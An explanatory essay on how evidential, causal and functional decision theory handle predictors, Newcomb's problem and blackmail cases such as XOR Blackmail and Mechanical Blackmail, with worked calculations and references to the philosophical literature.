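# Threats by Predictors: How Evidential and Causal Decision Theory Respond, and Whether a Superintelligent AI Could Make Such Threats Credible

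## Predictors, threats and the two decision theories

In decision theory, a predictor is an agent that forecasts your choice, usually by modelling how you reason, and acts on the forecast before you choose. The best-known predictors in the literature hand out money, but others make threats. A blackmailer who can predict which people will pay has no reason to threaten the rest, so anyone who receives a demand from such a blackmailer has to wonder whether they were targeted because they are willing to pay.

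Two theories of rational choice dominate the discussion. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should take the act that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should take the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot cause. In ordinary life the two nearly always agree, because an act is usually a sign of a good outcome only when it helps produce that outcome. They can disagree when a predictor is involved, because your choice is strong evidence about what the predictor foresaw but comes too late to affect it.

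### How each theory values an act

EDT agents and CDT agents (people who follow the one theory or the other) both maximise expected utility. They list the states the world might be in, multiply the utility of the act in each state by a probability for that state, and add up the results. They differ only over which probability to use:

EDT: value of an act = sum over states of P(state | act) × utility of the act in that state

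CDT: value of an act = sum over states of P(state | do(act)) × utility of the act in that state

P(state | act) is a conditional probability: how likely the state is, given that you took the act. The "do" in P(state | do(act)) comes from Judea Pearl's work on causation and stands for an intervention from outside. A low barometer needle is good evidence of a storm, so P(storm | needle low) is high. But if you push the needle down yourself, you learn nothing about the weather, so P(storm | do(needle low)) is just the usual chance of a storm. A CDT agent evaluates her own act as if an outside intervention had set it. Formally, as Sjölander (2026) explains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, you delete the equation that normally determines the act, put in the value you want to consider, and work out the consequences. This changes only what lies downstream of the act, so everything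 upstream stays as it was, including the traits that a predictor might have noticed in you.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. In the version in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or take both. Before leaving, a predictor with a record of 99% accuracy put the million in the opaque box if and only if she predicted that you would take only that box.

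| | She foresaw one box | She foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

An EDT agent treats her choice as evidence about the column she is in:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the million is already there, and p is the same whatever he does now:

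One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one for every value of p, so the causal decision theorist takes both. A competent predictor anticipates this, so he usually gets $1,000.

Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives an appealing argument for taking both boxes. Suppose a friend helped to fill the boxes and can signal which choice would earn you more. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know her advice without looking, so it seems you should follow it.

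The argument for taking one box, which philosophers call "Why ain'cha rich?", is that people who do so get rich. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, answers it with a parallel case. Suppose that someone fills the box only for people with blue eyes, and that blue-eyed people happen to take one box. They get rich, but only because they had better opportunities, and each of them still gave up $1,000 they could have had. Wells thinks that Newcomb's predictor likewise favours people with a certain trait in their brains. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the comparison overlooks what a predictor does. Nobody can choose their eye colour, but to get the million you only need to predictably take one box. The same disagreement arises with threats. If a predictor extorts only people who would pay, their losses might show that they choose badly, or only that they are unlucky enough to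 be attractive targets.

EDT has its own problem, which is that it can recommend an act because the act is a sign of something good, even though the act does nothing to bring that good about. The philosopher David Lewis described this as managing the news. Imagine that smoking is harmless but that a gene causes both the desire to smoke and cancer. In Schwarz's toy example, the chance of cancer is 80% if you smoke and 20% if you abstain, and smoking adds one unit of utility either way. EDT then values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2, so it recommends giving up a harmless pleasure to avoid a bad sign. Defenders of EDT answer with the "tickle defence": you would already feel the desire, and once you know about it, acting on it is no further evidence of the gene. For this example, the defence looks both medically realistic and logically sound. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject EDT, concede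 that the smoking case treats it unfairly and suggest that philosophers stop using the case. They prefer to make the objection with cases to which the tickle defence does not apply.

These results don't require a perfect predictor. If the predictor is equally accurate whichever choice the agent makes, an EDT agent takes one box as long as the probability of a correct prediction is above 0.5005. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times larger than the $1,000 she gives up. With only $2,000 at stake in the opaque box, the predictor would have to be right more than 75% of the time. A CDT agent takes both boxes however accurate the predictor is. The predictor could use a mental model, some notes or a computer simulation, provided that the prediction tends to match what the agent goes on to choose. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories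 with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, point out that people seldom meet exact copies of themselves or reliable predictors of their behaviour, but that AI systems might do so often, since others can duplicate or inspect their code.

### When you can see inside the box

In another version, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts in the million if and only if she predicts that you will leave the thousand behind when you see both boxes full. You see that both are full.

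CDT still favours taking both boxes, for the same reason as before. EDT now agrees, because you can see the million and your choice is no longer evidence about whether it is there. Taking both gets you $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. The predictor can follow this reasoning too, so EDT and CDT agents will almost always find the second box empty and leave with $1,000.

An EDT agent would therefore pay to stay ignorant. In one of Schwarz's exercises, the predictor threatens to reveal the contents of the opaque box unless you hand over £100,000. If the predictor is 95% accurate, an EDT agent who pays will take one box and expect £950,000 less the fee. If she doesn't pay, she will take both boxes whatever she sees, and expects only £51,000, so she pays. Wells calculates that at 90% accuracy she would give up as much as $799,000 to avoid looking. A CDT agent would pay nothing, because she would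 take both boxes anyway.

Both kinds of agent would do better with a precommitment, which means binding yourself to a later act so that you cannot change your mind when the time comes. Before the prediction, either would sign a contract that forced them to leave the thousand behind. Causal decision theorists can accept this because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, they can hold that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box and still irrational to take one box. Yudkowsky and Soares find that unsatisfying, partly because precommitment often means giving something up and takes foresight, and you may not know that anyone is going to predict you.

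Derek Parfit's hitchhiker case shows how both theories can leave an agent worse off. You are dying in the desert, and a driver will take you to the city if you will pay her $1,000 on arrival. She cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once you are safe, paying has no good effects and is not evidence of anything good, so neither a CDT agent nor an EDT agent would pay. Neither can sincerely promise to pay, so the driver leaves them both in the desert.

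Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) to deal with such cases. FDT says you should choose as if setting the output of your decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. Just as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum, you and an accurate model of you reach the same decision. In practice, you choose a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation, and stick to it even after you have seen how things turned out. With a 99% accurate predictor and transparent boxes, the policy of leaving the thousand behind when both boxes are full is worth about $990,000, while the policy of taking both is worth $11,000. An FDT agent therefore leaves the thousand behind even when it can see the million. MacDermott and colleagues attribute this choice to FDT agents not updating on what they have observed when they evaluate their options; a version of CDT with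 the same feature would make the same choice. FDT also requires you to reason about what would follow if a mathematical function had an output that it does not in fact have, and nobody has a general method for doing that, a large gap that Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge.

### Who holds which view

CDT seems to have the larger following among philosophers. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 respondents to the 2020 PhilPapers Survey's question on Newcomb's problem favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and 31% gave some other answer. Another 714 people skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. These figures are only a rough measure of support for the theories, since people can take one box for reasons unrelated to EDT.

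The classic statements of CDT come from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Brian Skyrms, David Lewis and James Joyce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also cites recent work in its favour, including an argument by Nielsen (2024) that only CDT respects the value of information, which EDT agents violate when they pay to avoid looking in a box. The most prominent living defender of EDT is Arif Ahmed, whose book-length case against CDT draws on economics and quantum mechanics as well as thought experiments, according to its PhilPapers abstract. Preston Greene defends one-boxing differently, by asking which dispositions bring about the most of what matters. This "success-first" approach supports taking one box even when both are transparent, according to a review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Sjölander, writing in June 2026, still finds no consensus,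 and blames this partly on authors who claim that one theory outperforms another without saying how they measure performance. That complaint is fair, especially for threats, because a theory can look good if you count losses only among people who have already received a threat, and bad if you also count the people whom nobody bothered to threaten.

### Threats and credibility

A threat is a declared conditional plan to harm someone unless they comply, made in order to gain their compliance. Someone who tells you that the bridge ahead will collapse under your lorry is giving a warning, because the harm is not part of a plan to make you do anything. A creditor who says that he will sue if you don't pay is also giving a warning if suing would be worth his while whether or not he had mentioned it. An offer proposes a benefit. The driver in the desert makes an offer, since if she drives away you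 are no worse off than if she had never come. In lecture notes on strategic commitment, Slantchev (2014) similarly defines a threat as a pledge to impose costs and a promise as a pledge to provide benefits.

A credible threat is one that the target has good reason to expect will be carried out if they refuse. Many threats have trouble meeting this standard. Suppose a man is thinking of demanding $1,000 from a farmer and threatening to burn down a barn worth $50,000. Arson carries a risk of prison that he would pay $5,000 to avoid. Game theorists analyse this by backward induction, which means working out the last move first and reasoning back from there. The last move is the man's choice whether to burn the barn after the farmer has refused. Burning it would gain him nothing and expose him to the risk of prison, so he wouldn't do it. The farmer can see this and would refuse. The man can see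 that the farmer would refuse, so he never makes the threat.

Real people do make such threats, and sometimes they get paid. One reason is that the farmer doesn't need to be sure the man would carry out the threat. Paying is worth $1,000 to him if it lowers the chance of a fire by more than two percentage points, so a small doubt about the man's rationality may be enough. If the man might burn the barn even after being paid, paying lowers that chance by less. Another reason is that the man may have found a way to commit himself to the threat. Slantchev groups the methods under reducing your freedom of action, changing your future payoffs and manipulating risk. The man could, for instance, stake his reputation with other farmers on always punishing a refusal. Slantchev also rejects the common idea that a credible threat has to hurt the target more than it hurts the person who carries it out.

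The economist Thomas Schelling put the problem of making threats credible at the centre of his work on nuclear deterrence. In *The Art of Commitment*, he observes that nations bluff, but also make threats sincerely and then change their minds. So a sincere threat may still not be credible. The target needs a reason to think that the threatener will still want to carry it out after a refusal, or will no longer have a choice. Schelling contrasts Churchill's vow to fight on the beaches, which nobody thought he had stopped to calculate afresh, with Britain's declaration of war over Poland, which was a policy decision.

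Predicting who will refuse can make it profitable for the threatener to commit to always following through. With that commitment, he makes a profit only when fewer than one in six of his targets refuse. If he threatened farmers at random, half would refuse and he would lose an average of $2,000 per threat. If he chose his targets so well that only one in a hundred refused, he would gain an average of $940 per threat.

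The farmer's situation now resembles the transparent boxes. If the man would have stayed away from anyone he expected to refuse, being a known refuser is very valuable, but the farmer has already received the demand. If he believes that the man will follow through, paying costs $1,000 and refusing costs $50,000. Refusing would be both evidence of the fire and a cause of it, so EDT and CDT both recommend paying. A predictor who knows that the farmer follows either theory can therefore expect him to pay.

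## The termite letter: a case where evidential decision theory pays

The farmer with the barn gets the same advice from both theories because refusing would be a sign of the fire and would also bring it about. In a case that decision theorists call XOR Blackmail, refusing is a sign of disaster but does nothing to cause it, and the two theories give opposite advice. ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or", meaning that exactly one of two statements is true.)

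As Yudkowsky and Soares tell it, you have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would do $1,000,000 of damage, but you don't know whether it is true. A predictor who is greedy but has a strong reputation for honesty finds out. She also predicts what you would do if you received a certain letter from her. The letter asks for $1,000 and explains her rule, which is to send it only if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and will refuse. Suppose for now that she never makes a mistake.

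| | You would pay | You would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| No termites | She sends the letter | No letter |
| Termites | No letter | She sends the letter |

The letter arrives. Should you pay?

An EDT agent asks what each act would tell her. She has the letter, so if she pays she must have a sound house, and if she refuses she must have termites:

Pay: 0 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = a loss of $1,000

Refuse: 1 × $1,000,000 = a loss of $1,000,000

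She pays. A CDT agent starts from some probability q that he has termites, given everything he knows, including that the letter came. The termites were either there or not there before the predictor wrote to him, so q is the same whatever he does now:

Pay: a loss of q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Refuse: a loss of q × $1,000,000

Refusing is $1,000 better for every value of q, so he refuses. He can probably work out that q is 1, since he knows that he refuses such demands and that refusers get the letter only when they have termites.

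An FDT agent also refuses, but for a different reason. Yudkowsky and Soares think the CDT agent is right to refuse but find his reasoning odd. He believes that if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and had termites, and would have been $1,000 poorer. But that would mean the predictor had made a mistake, and theAI in this case is assumed never to make one.

The case first appeared as Evidential Blackmail in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014; later papers usually cite the 2015 version). The original victim is an AI that trades shares. It thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal at a company it has invested in, which would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher who has the AI's source code, and can predict it perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends the AI a message asking for $100 million in two cases: if there is no scandal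 and the AI will pay, or if there is a scandal and it won't. An AI that followed EDT would expect to lose $100 million if it paid and $150 million if it didn't, so it would pay. The researcher could collect from it 249 times out of 250. On average, the payments would cost the AI $99.6 million, and the scandal would cost it $600,000.

### Predictors who make mistakes

The argument also works with a fallible predictor. Suppose that 1% of houses like yours have termites, and that the predictor is right about your choice 90% of the time, whichever choice you make and whether or not you have termites. She still follows her rule honestly, but applies it to a prediction that may be wrong. A payer with termites now gets a letter only if the predictor mistook her for a refuser. By Bayes' rule:

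P(termites | letter, pay) = (0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.9) ≈ 0.1%

P(termites | letter, refuse) = (0.01 × 0.9) / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 8.3%

Under EDT, the expected loss is about $2,100 if the agent pays and about $83,300 if the agent refuses. The agent would still pay if the predictor raised the price to $82,000, even though the expected loss from termites was only $10,000 before the letter came.

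At the original price of $1,000, an accuracy of about 51.3% is enough to make her pay. In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, a 2017 exchange with an anonymous correspondent published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Soares guessed that 51% would probably be enough if termites were expensive enough compared with the payment. With a 1% risk of termites, 51% falls just short, but with a 2% risk it is enough. The threshold is low because the predictor asks for so little compared with the possible loss. In Evidential Blackmail, the researcher demands two thirds of the possible loss, and the scandal is unlikely to begin with, so the researcher would need an accuracy of about 99.8%.

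### Before the letter arrives

You can also compare people who would pay with people who would refuse before anyone has received a letter. Let p be the risk of termites, and suppose again that the predictor is infallible. The average losses are:

Refusers: p × $1,000,000

Payers: p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000

If the risk is 1%, refusers lose $10,000 on average and payers lose $10,990. Payers are just as likely as refusers to have termites. They lose more because they get a demand for money when they don't have them.

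An EDT agent accepts this calculation. Before the letter arrives, binding herself to refuse would give her no evidence about whether she has termites, because her choice is linked to the state of her house only once she has received the letter. She would therefore pay up to $990 for a contract that stopped her from ever paying the predictor. Without such a contract, she can be 99% sure that the letter will come and that she will pay.

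There is nothing wrong with changing your mind when you learn something, but it is strange that she foresees the change, expects it to cost her money and would pay to prevent it. However, CDT agents would sign a similar contract before facing Newcomb's problem, and Schwarz calls it standard lore in decision theory that it is sometimes better to be irrational. So an evidentialist (someone who accepts EDT) could say that being the sort of person who refuses is useful, but that refusing is still a mistake once you have the letter.

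Another option is to change the theory. In *notes on can you control the past*, Soares and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith agree that letters like this one make EDT exploitable. They also discuss being "updateless", meaning acting as you would have committed to act before you learned what you now know. An updateless evidentialist would refuse to pay, for the same reason an ordinary one would sign the contract. But she would also have to leave the $1,000 behind when she could see that both of Newcomb's boxes were full, which many people find harder to accept than paying the predictor.

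### Who ends up richer?

In Newcomb's problem, evidentialists can ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. It might seem that they can ask refusers the same thing. Imagine 100,000 owners who would pay and 100,000 who would refuse, with a 1% risk of termites and a predictor who is 90% accurate:

| | Payers | Refusers |
|---|---|---|
| Owners with termites | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Letters to owners without termites | 89,100 | 9,900 |
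| Letters to owners with termites | 100 | 900 |
| Average loss among people who get a letter | $2,121 | $83,333 |
| Average loss among everyone | $10,892 | $10,000 |

Overall, termites are just as common among payers as among refusers. Payers are far better off among people who get a letter because that comparison leaves out 900 of the 1,000 payers with termites, who never got one.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein, 2024) sets out the standard causal answer to "Why ain'cha rich?" for Newcomb's problem, which is that two-boxers do better than one-boxers whether or not the room they walk into has a million dollars in it. Evidentialists can reply that one-boxers walk into much better rooms. That reply fails for the termite letter, because payers don't live in better houses. Among owners of sound houses, refusers lose nothing and most payers lose $1,000. Among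 owners with termites, everyone loses $1,000,000, and a few payers who get a letter by mistake lose another $1,000. Refusers do better in the population as a whole and at least as well in each kind of house. Payers do better only among the people to whom the predictor sent the letter.

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that the money evidentialists make in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise to other problems. The termite letter supports his argument.

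### Paying because of the evidence you have

An evidentialist can defend paying without claiming that payers are richer overall. She can argue that, because she has received the letter, she has no reason to care how well her choice would have worked out for people who haven't.

The commenter jacob_cannell makes this argument under *Found Paper*, a 2023 post by the gears to ascension on the forum LessWrong. In the problem, you have already received the letter, which rules out two of the four possibilities. In the two that remain, you either pay and have no termites or refuse and have them, so he thinks the choice is obvious. He agrees that before the letter arrives you should commit to refusing, and says that EDT would do this. Another commenter, Heighn, replies with the comparison of payers and refusers, and argues that being a payer affects only whether you get the letter.

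They also disagree about what you can influence. According to jacob_cannell, facing a perfect predictor is roughly equivalent to time travel, because your future choice has already affected the past. Heighn accepts that your choice influences the prediction, but denies that it influences the termites. I think Heighn has the stronger argument, because even if your choice can affect the earlier prediction, the predictor did not put the termites in your house.

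Soares's correspondent in the exchange that MIRI published shared jacob_cannell's worry that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but paying seems best once the letter has come. Soares replies by listing four possible worlds, with and without termites and with and without a letter. If the predictor is accurate, you can only choose between two pairs of these worlds. If your policy is to refuse, you get the letter only when you have termites. If your policy is to pay, you get it only when you don't. Neither policy changes how likely termites are, so all you get for your $1,000 is a letter that comes when you don't have termites instead of when you do.

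This reasoning deliberately ignores the fact that you are holding the letter, and an evidentialist may well object to ignoring evidence. But you can refuse to pay without ignoring it. The CDT agent takes full account of the letter, concludes that he almost certainly has termites, and still sees no point in paying. He rejects the idea that an act is worth doing because of what he would learn from it about his house.

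### Managing the news

Lewis complained that EDT treats managing the news as rational, like an ostrich burying its head in the sand, but managing the news is surprisingly hard if you are rational. In *Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith (2021) imagines that you are 70% sure your candidate lost yesterday's election. Refusing to read the newspaper, or scribbling a victory headline across its front page, would leave you just as sure that she lost, so EDT recommends neither. Carlsmith is sympathetic to EDT and thinks philosophers dismiss it too quickly, partly because many supposed examples of managing the news fail on closer inspection. Yet he calls XOR Blackmail "pretty solidly damning".

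Managing the news would work with the letter, unlike with the newspaper. An EDT agent who pays becomes confident, with good reason, that her house is sound. The house is sound, and it was already sound before she paid.

According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Arif Ahmed answers the ostrich charge by reserving the term "ostrich-like" for theories that recommend manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fantastic. EDT doesn't recommend the pill, because taking it would be no evidence that things are going well. Isaacs and Levinstein accept this, but they think EDT gives bad advice whether or not it is called ostrich-like.

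### Two repairs for EDT

The tickle defence worked for EDT in the smoking case because a smoker can notice her own desire to smoke. Termites don't give anyone a desire to refuse letters, so there is no tickle to notice. Refusing is linked to termites because of how the predictor chooses whom to write to.

Selection often creates correlations like this. Suppose a drama school admits only people who are either talented or well connected. Among its students, bad acting is a sign of good connections. But a student who acts badly on purpose learns nothing about her connections, because the school didn't select her for that. The predictor selects people for what they will deliberately do, so even a deliberate payment is evidence of a sound house. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that an EDT agent would pay even if she knew herself perfectly. Soares and Levinstein (2017) chose the letter over the smoking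 case in *Cheating Death in Damascus* partly for this reason. Yudkowsky and Soares point out another flaw in the smoking case. If everyone followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so there would be no correlation between smoking and the disease for them to worry about. The letter would still work if everyone followed EDT.

A more ambitious form of the tickle defence, developed by Ellery Eells, might help. Eells supposed that Newcomb's predictor works from your beliefs and desires. If you know these as well as the predictor does, you can tell what was predicted, and your act gives you no further evidence about it. An agent with that much self-knowledge could read the letter, work out whether she had termites and keep her money. But this works only if the predictor reads the agent's inclinations rather than foreseeing her final choice, and it also makes EDT take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Carlsmith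 says he is interested in EDT largely because he wants to take one box, so for him the repair would remove much of the theory's appeal.

Richard Jeffrey suggested a different repair, which is to choose only ratifiable acts. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once you assume you have decided to do it. Suppose the EDT agent has decided to pay and considers refusing at the last moment. If the predictor foresees last-moment changes too, refusing would still be evidence of termites, so paying is ratifiable. Refusing isn't, because an agent who had decided to refuse would see a last-moment payment as evidence that there are no termites. If the predictor foresees decisions but not last-moment changes, only refusing is ratifiable, so the EDT agent refuses. But with that kind of predictor, an agent who chooses only ratifiable acts also takes both of Newcomb's boxes.

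Yudkowsky and Soares say the only way to stop a standard EDT agent from paying an infallible predictor is to make her certain that she won't pay. The probability of termites given that she pays is then undefined, so she can't consider paying. They dismiss this solution with a remark borrowed from James Joyce that a theory of rational choice shouldn't need someone else to identify the right act and convince the agent that she will choose it.

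### Doing without the predictor

Few people will ever get a letter from an honest, greedy predictor. If EDT went wrong only in such contrived cases, an evidentialist might reasonably dismiss the objection. Critics have therefore looked for cases that support the same objection but don't involve a predictor.

Yudkowsky and Soares offer an example in which you can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit your brain and make you do the opposite of what you would have done, in which case you will need a $1,000 check-up. Suppose an EDT agent believes she almost always takes the $1. For her, taking the $100 would be evidence that a ray had hit her and that she would lose $900 overall, so she takes the $1, which confirms her belief. A CDT agent with the same belief about himself would take the $100 and prove it wrong. The weak point of the example is the initial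 belief, since it is hard to see why anyone would start out expecting to take the $1.

In a more careful example from Isaacs and Levinstein, called Torture, kidnappers are holding a man named John. They have privately flipped a fair coin, and will release him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. First they put him through two rounds with a coloured light, and erase his memory after the first. The light is red with 90% probability if the coin landed tails and 10% probability if it landed heads, and is otherwise green. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to rig the device to show red in any later round. He is certain that he will make the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light, and doesn't know which round it is.

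If John is someone who refuses, the red light means a 90% chance of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may see red in both rounds. The second light is then no evidence, because he has rigged it, and the chance of torture is 90%. Or he may see green and then red, which cancel out and leave the chance at 50%. He can't tell which has happened, so his estimate should be between 50% and 90%. Paying is therefore good news, and EDT recommends it. CDT and FDT recommend keeping the dollar, because nothing he does affects the coin.

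It's easier to see what has gone wrong if you imagine 1,000 prisoners whose coins landed tails and 1,000 whose coins landed heads:

| | If they all pay | If they all refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Red lights seen by prisoners facing torture | 1,890 | 1,800 |
| Red lights seen by prisoners facing release | 290 | 200 |
| Share of red lights that precede torture | 86.7% | 90% |
| Prisoners tortured | 1,000 | 1,000 |

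The payers have arranged to see more red lights, so each one is less alarming. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns you the day before you get a migraine and, for an extra fee, also sends you random false alarms. Each warning would then be less worrying, but you would have just as many migraines. Under EDT, you wouldn't buy false alarms for the future, since they wouldn't change how many migraines you expect. But if a warning had just arrived, learning that you had bought them in the past would be good news. John pays now because paying now is evidence that he paid earlier.

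The calculation depends on a view about self-locating belief, which is belief about who or where you are. Some philosophers hold that evidence about your own place in the world should never change your beliefs about what the world is like. On their view, John learns only that he sees a red light at least once. This has a 59% probability whether he pays or refuses, and given that he sees one, the chance of torture is about 84% either way. Paying no longer indicates a lower chance of torture, so under EDT he should refuse.

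Isaacs and Levinstein say that most experts reject this view, but they also alter the case so that the result doesn't depend on whether the view is right. A second coin decides which round has a bright light and which has a dim one. John then can't have the same experience twice, and he learns, for example, that he sees a dim red light. Isaacs and Levinstein argue that on every major theory of self-locating belief, the chance of torture is 86.7% if he pays and 90% if he refuses, so EDT again recommends paying.

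They consider Torture a stronger case than the termite letter because John only has to predict himself, and because he tampers with the signal directly. Torture still needs memory erasure or, in another variant, a twin who is sure to make the same choice. They concede that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change EDT's advice, but they distrust such requirements, which sometimes rule out every available act. The tickle defence doesn't help, since John's actual choice matters, whatever inclination he feels beforehand. The "why aren't you rich?" objection doesn't work against the refusers, because they face torture exactly as often as the payers and have more money.

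### Is the letter a threat?

Yudkowsky objects to the name "XOR Blackmail" because the letter isn't what people normally mean by blackmail. *The Solution to the Real Blackmail Paradox* (Levy 2007) describes ordinary blackmail as a threat to reveal damaging information unless you pay. The predictor doesn't threaten to reveal anything. Her letter isn't any other kind of threat either, because a threat requires a plan to harm the target and she has none. She did not bring the termites and won't send more if you refuse.

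An online essay, *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, suggests comparing your options with a default in which nobody interferes. A blackmailer forces you to choose between two harmful options, whereas the predictor adds only one, paying her. If you refuse, you are where you would have been without her, except that you now have a free and reliable warning about termites. EDT agents still feel that they are choosing between two harms, because they treat the termites as if refusing brought them.

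The predictor can make money easily this way because she doesn't need to make a threat credible. The man who threatened the farmer had to convince him that he would burn the barn after a refusal, at some risk to himself, but the predictor has nothing to carry out. She does need people to believe that she is honest and good at predicting, so she has to follow her rule even when it earns her nothing, which means writing to refusers who have termites.

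She does resemble an extortionist in one way, since she makes her money by finding people who will pay. A reputation for refusing keeps her letters away from houses without termites, just as it would have kept the man away from the farmer. But if a refuser does get her letter, he loses nothing by refusing, whereas the farmer would lose his barn.

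## Mechanical blackmail: a case where both theories pay

The sender of the termite letter has no harm to carry out, but an ordinary blackmailer has to convince her victim that she will reveal his secret if he refuses. This is hard when the secret would hurt her too. Suppose a blackmailer has a document that incriminates both of you. If it came out, each of you would lose $1,000,000. She asks you for $1,000, and will decide whether to publish once she has your answer:

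| | She publishes | She keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| You have paid | You lose $1,001,000; she loses $999,000 | You lose $1,000; she gains $1,000 |
| You have refused | You each lose $1,000,000 | Neither of you gains or loses |

If you refuse, publishing would cost her $1,000,000 and gain her nothing. A blackmailer who follows CDT keeps quiet because publishing has only bad effects. One who follows EDT also keeps quiet, because she already knows that you have refused, so publishing could not be a sign that you are about to give in. You might have paid if you had thought her vengeful, but it is too late to change that. You can work this out and refuse, so she has no reason to make the demand.

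She is in the same position as the man who wanted the farmer's money, except that carrying out the threat would cost her $1,000,000 instead of $5,000. As with the farmer, you might still pay if you slightly doubt her rationality, since paying is worth it if it lowers the chance of publication by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

### A program she cannot stop

In Mechanical Blackmail, which Yudkowsky and Soares adapted from an earlier case, the blackmailer solves this problem with a computer program. Once started, the program sends you a letter and will publish the document unless you wire her $1,000 within 24 hours. She cannot stop it. She can also predict perfectly how you would respond to the letter, and she starts the program if and only if she predicts that you would pay.

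Once a victim refuses, the program publishes and she can't stop it, even though she would rather keep quiet. This also makes the program dangerous for her, because she gains $1,000 from each victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 over each one who refuses. She makes money only if fewer than one in 1,001 victims refuse, whereas the man with the matches could come out ahead even if almost one in six did.

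That is why she needs the prediction, which lets her choose victims who will pay. Without the program, the prediction would be little use to her, because anyone who reasoned through the table above would refuse, and she would only know that in advance.

In the original version, Counterfactual Blackmail, the victim is an AI that trades shares, like the one in Evidential Blackmail. A researcher who has the AI's source code and can predict it perfectly has written a virus that would crash the market, costing the AI and the researcher at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, then activates unless the AI has paid $100 million. The demand is so large that the researcher could break even with two in five victims refusing. But Soares and Fallenstein specify that the researcher is very risk-averse and releases the virus only when quite sure that the AI will pay.

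### Why both agents pay

When you get the letter, the program is already running. EDT and CDT agents both do the same sum:

Pay: a loss of $1,000

Refuse: a loss of $1,000,000

In the termite case, the CDT agent kept his money because paying could not change the state of his house. Here paying stops the program, so he pays. The EDT agent pays because refusing would be very bad news. Neither is mistaken about the facts. But the blackmailer can follow their reasoning as easily as they can, so she knows it is safe to start the program. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that both theories give blackmailers an incentive to exploit the people who follow them.

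Both agents can see that they would be better off as refusers. If the blackmailer never makes a mistake, payers always get a letter and refusers never do. So before she makes her prediction, either agent would pay up to $1,000 for a contract that forced him to refuse. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a CDT agent designing an AI to face this kind of blackmail would make it refuse, even though he would pay if he were blackmailed himself.

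### How late is too late to commit?

The two theories differ on how long such a contract stays worth having. Suppose you have known about the scheme from the start. The blackmailer studies you and makes her prediction on Monday. On Wednesday morning she starts the program if she expects you to pay, and at noon you check for a letter.

Someone offers you the contract on Tuesday. A CDT agent starts from some probability p that the blackmailer has already predicted payment. Signing now can't change that, so p is the same either way:

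Sign: a loss of p × $1,000,000

Don't sign: a loss of p × $1,000

He declines. He knows he is the kind of person who pays, so he thinks p is close to 1 and would give up almost $999,000 to avoid having to sign.

For an EDT agent, signing the contract would be evidence that the blackmailer had foreseen a refusal and would leave her alone, assuming the blackmailer took into account what the agent would do if offered a contract. The agent expects to lose nothing if she signs and $1,000 if she doesn't. She would still sign at one minute to noon on Wednesday, when the letter may be lying unread in front of her. Once she has read it, signing would commit her to losing $1,000,000. If she finds there is no letter, she no longer needs the contract.

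| When someone offers the contract | CDT agent | EDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prediction on Monday | Signs | Signs |
| After the prediction but before noon on Wednesday | Declines | Signs |
| After reading the letter | Declines | Declines |

The same deadlines apply in Newcomb's problem. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), a CDT agent signs a one-boxing contract only if she can do so before the prediction, while signing might still affect it. According to *Thoughts on the transparent Newcomb's problem*, an EDT agent who wants to leave the thousand behind has to understand the whole situation and have a chance to commit before she sees what is in the boxes.

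For a CDT agent, the deadline for committing is when the predictor gathers her evidence, which can be much earlier than the prediction. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) gives the example of a predictor who works from your genes. No commitment you make after you are born can causally affect her prediction, so a CDT agent would never see any point in committing to one box. An EDT agent would still take one box.

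Soares and Fallenstein turn this into a problem for AI in a case called Retro Blackmail. The researcher with the virus has copied the AI's original source code. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI can rewrite itself so that it will always refuse. The researcher knows this and has to predict whether it will.

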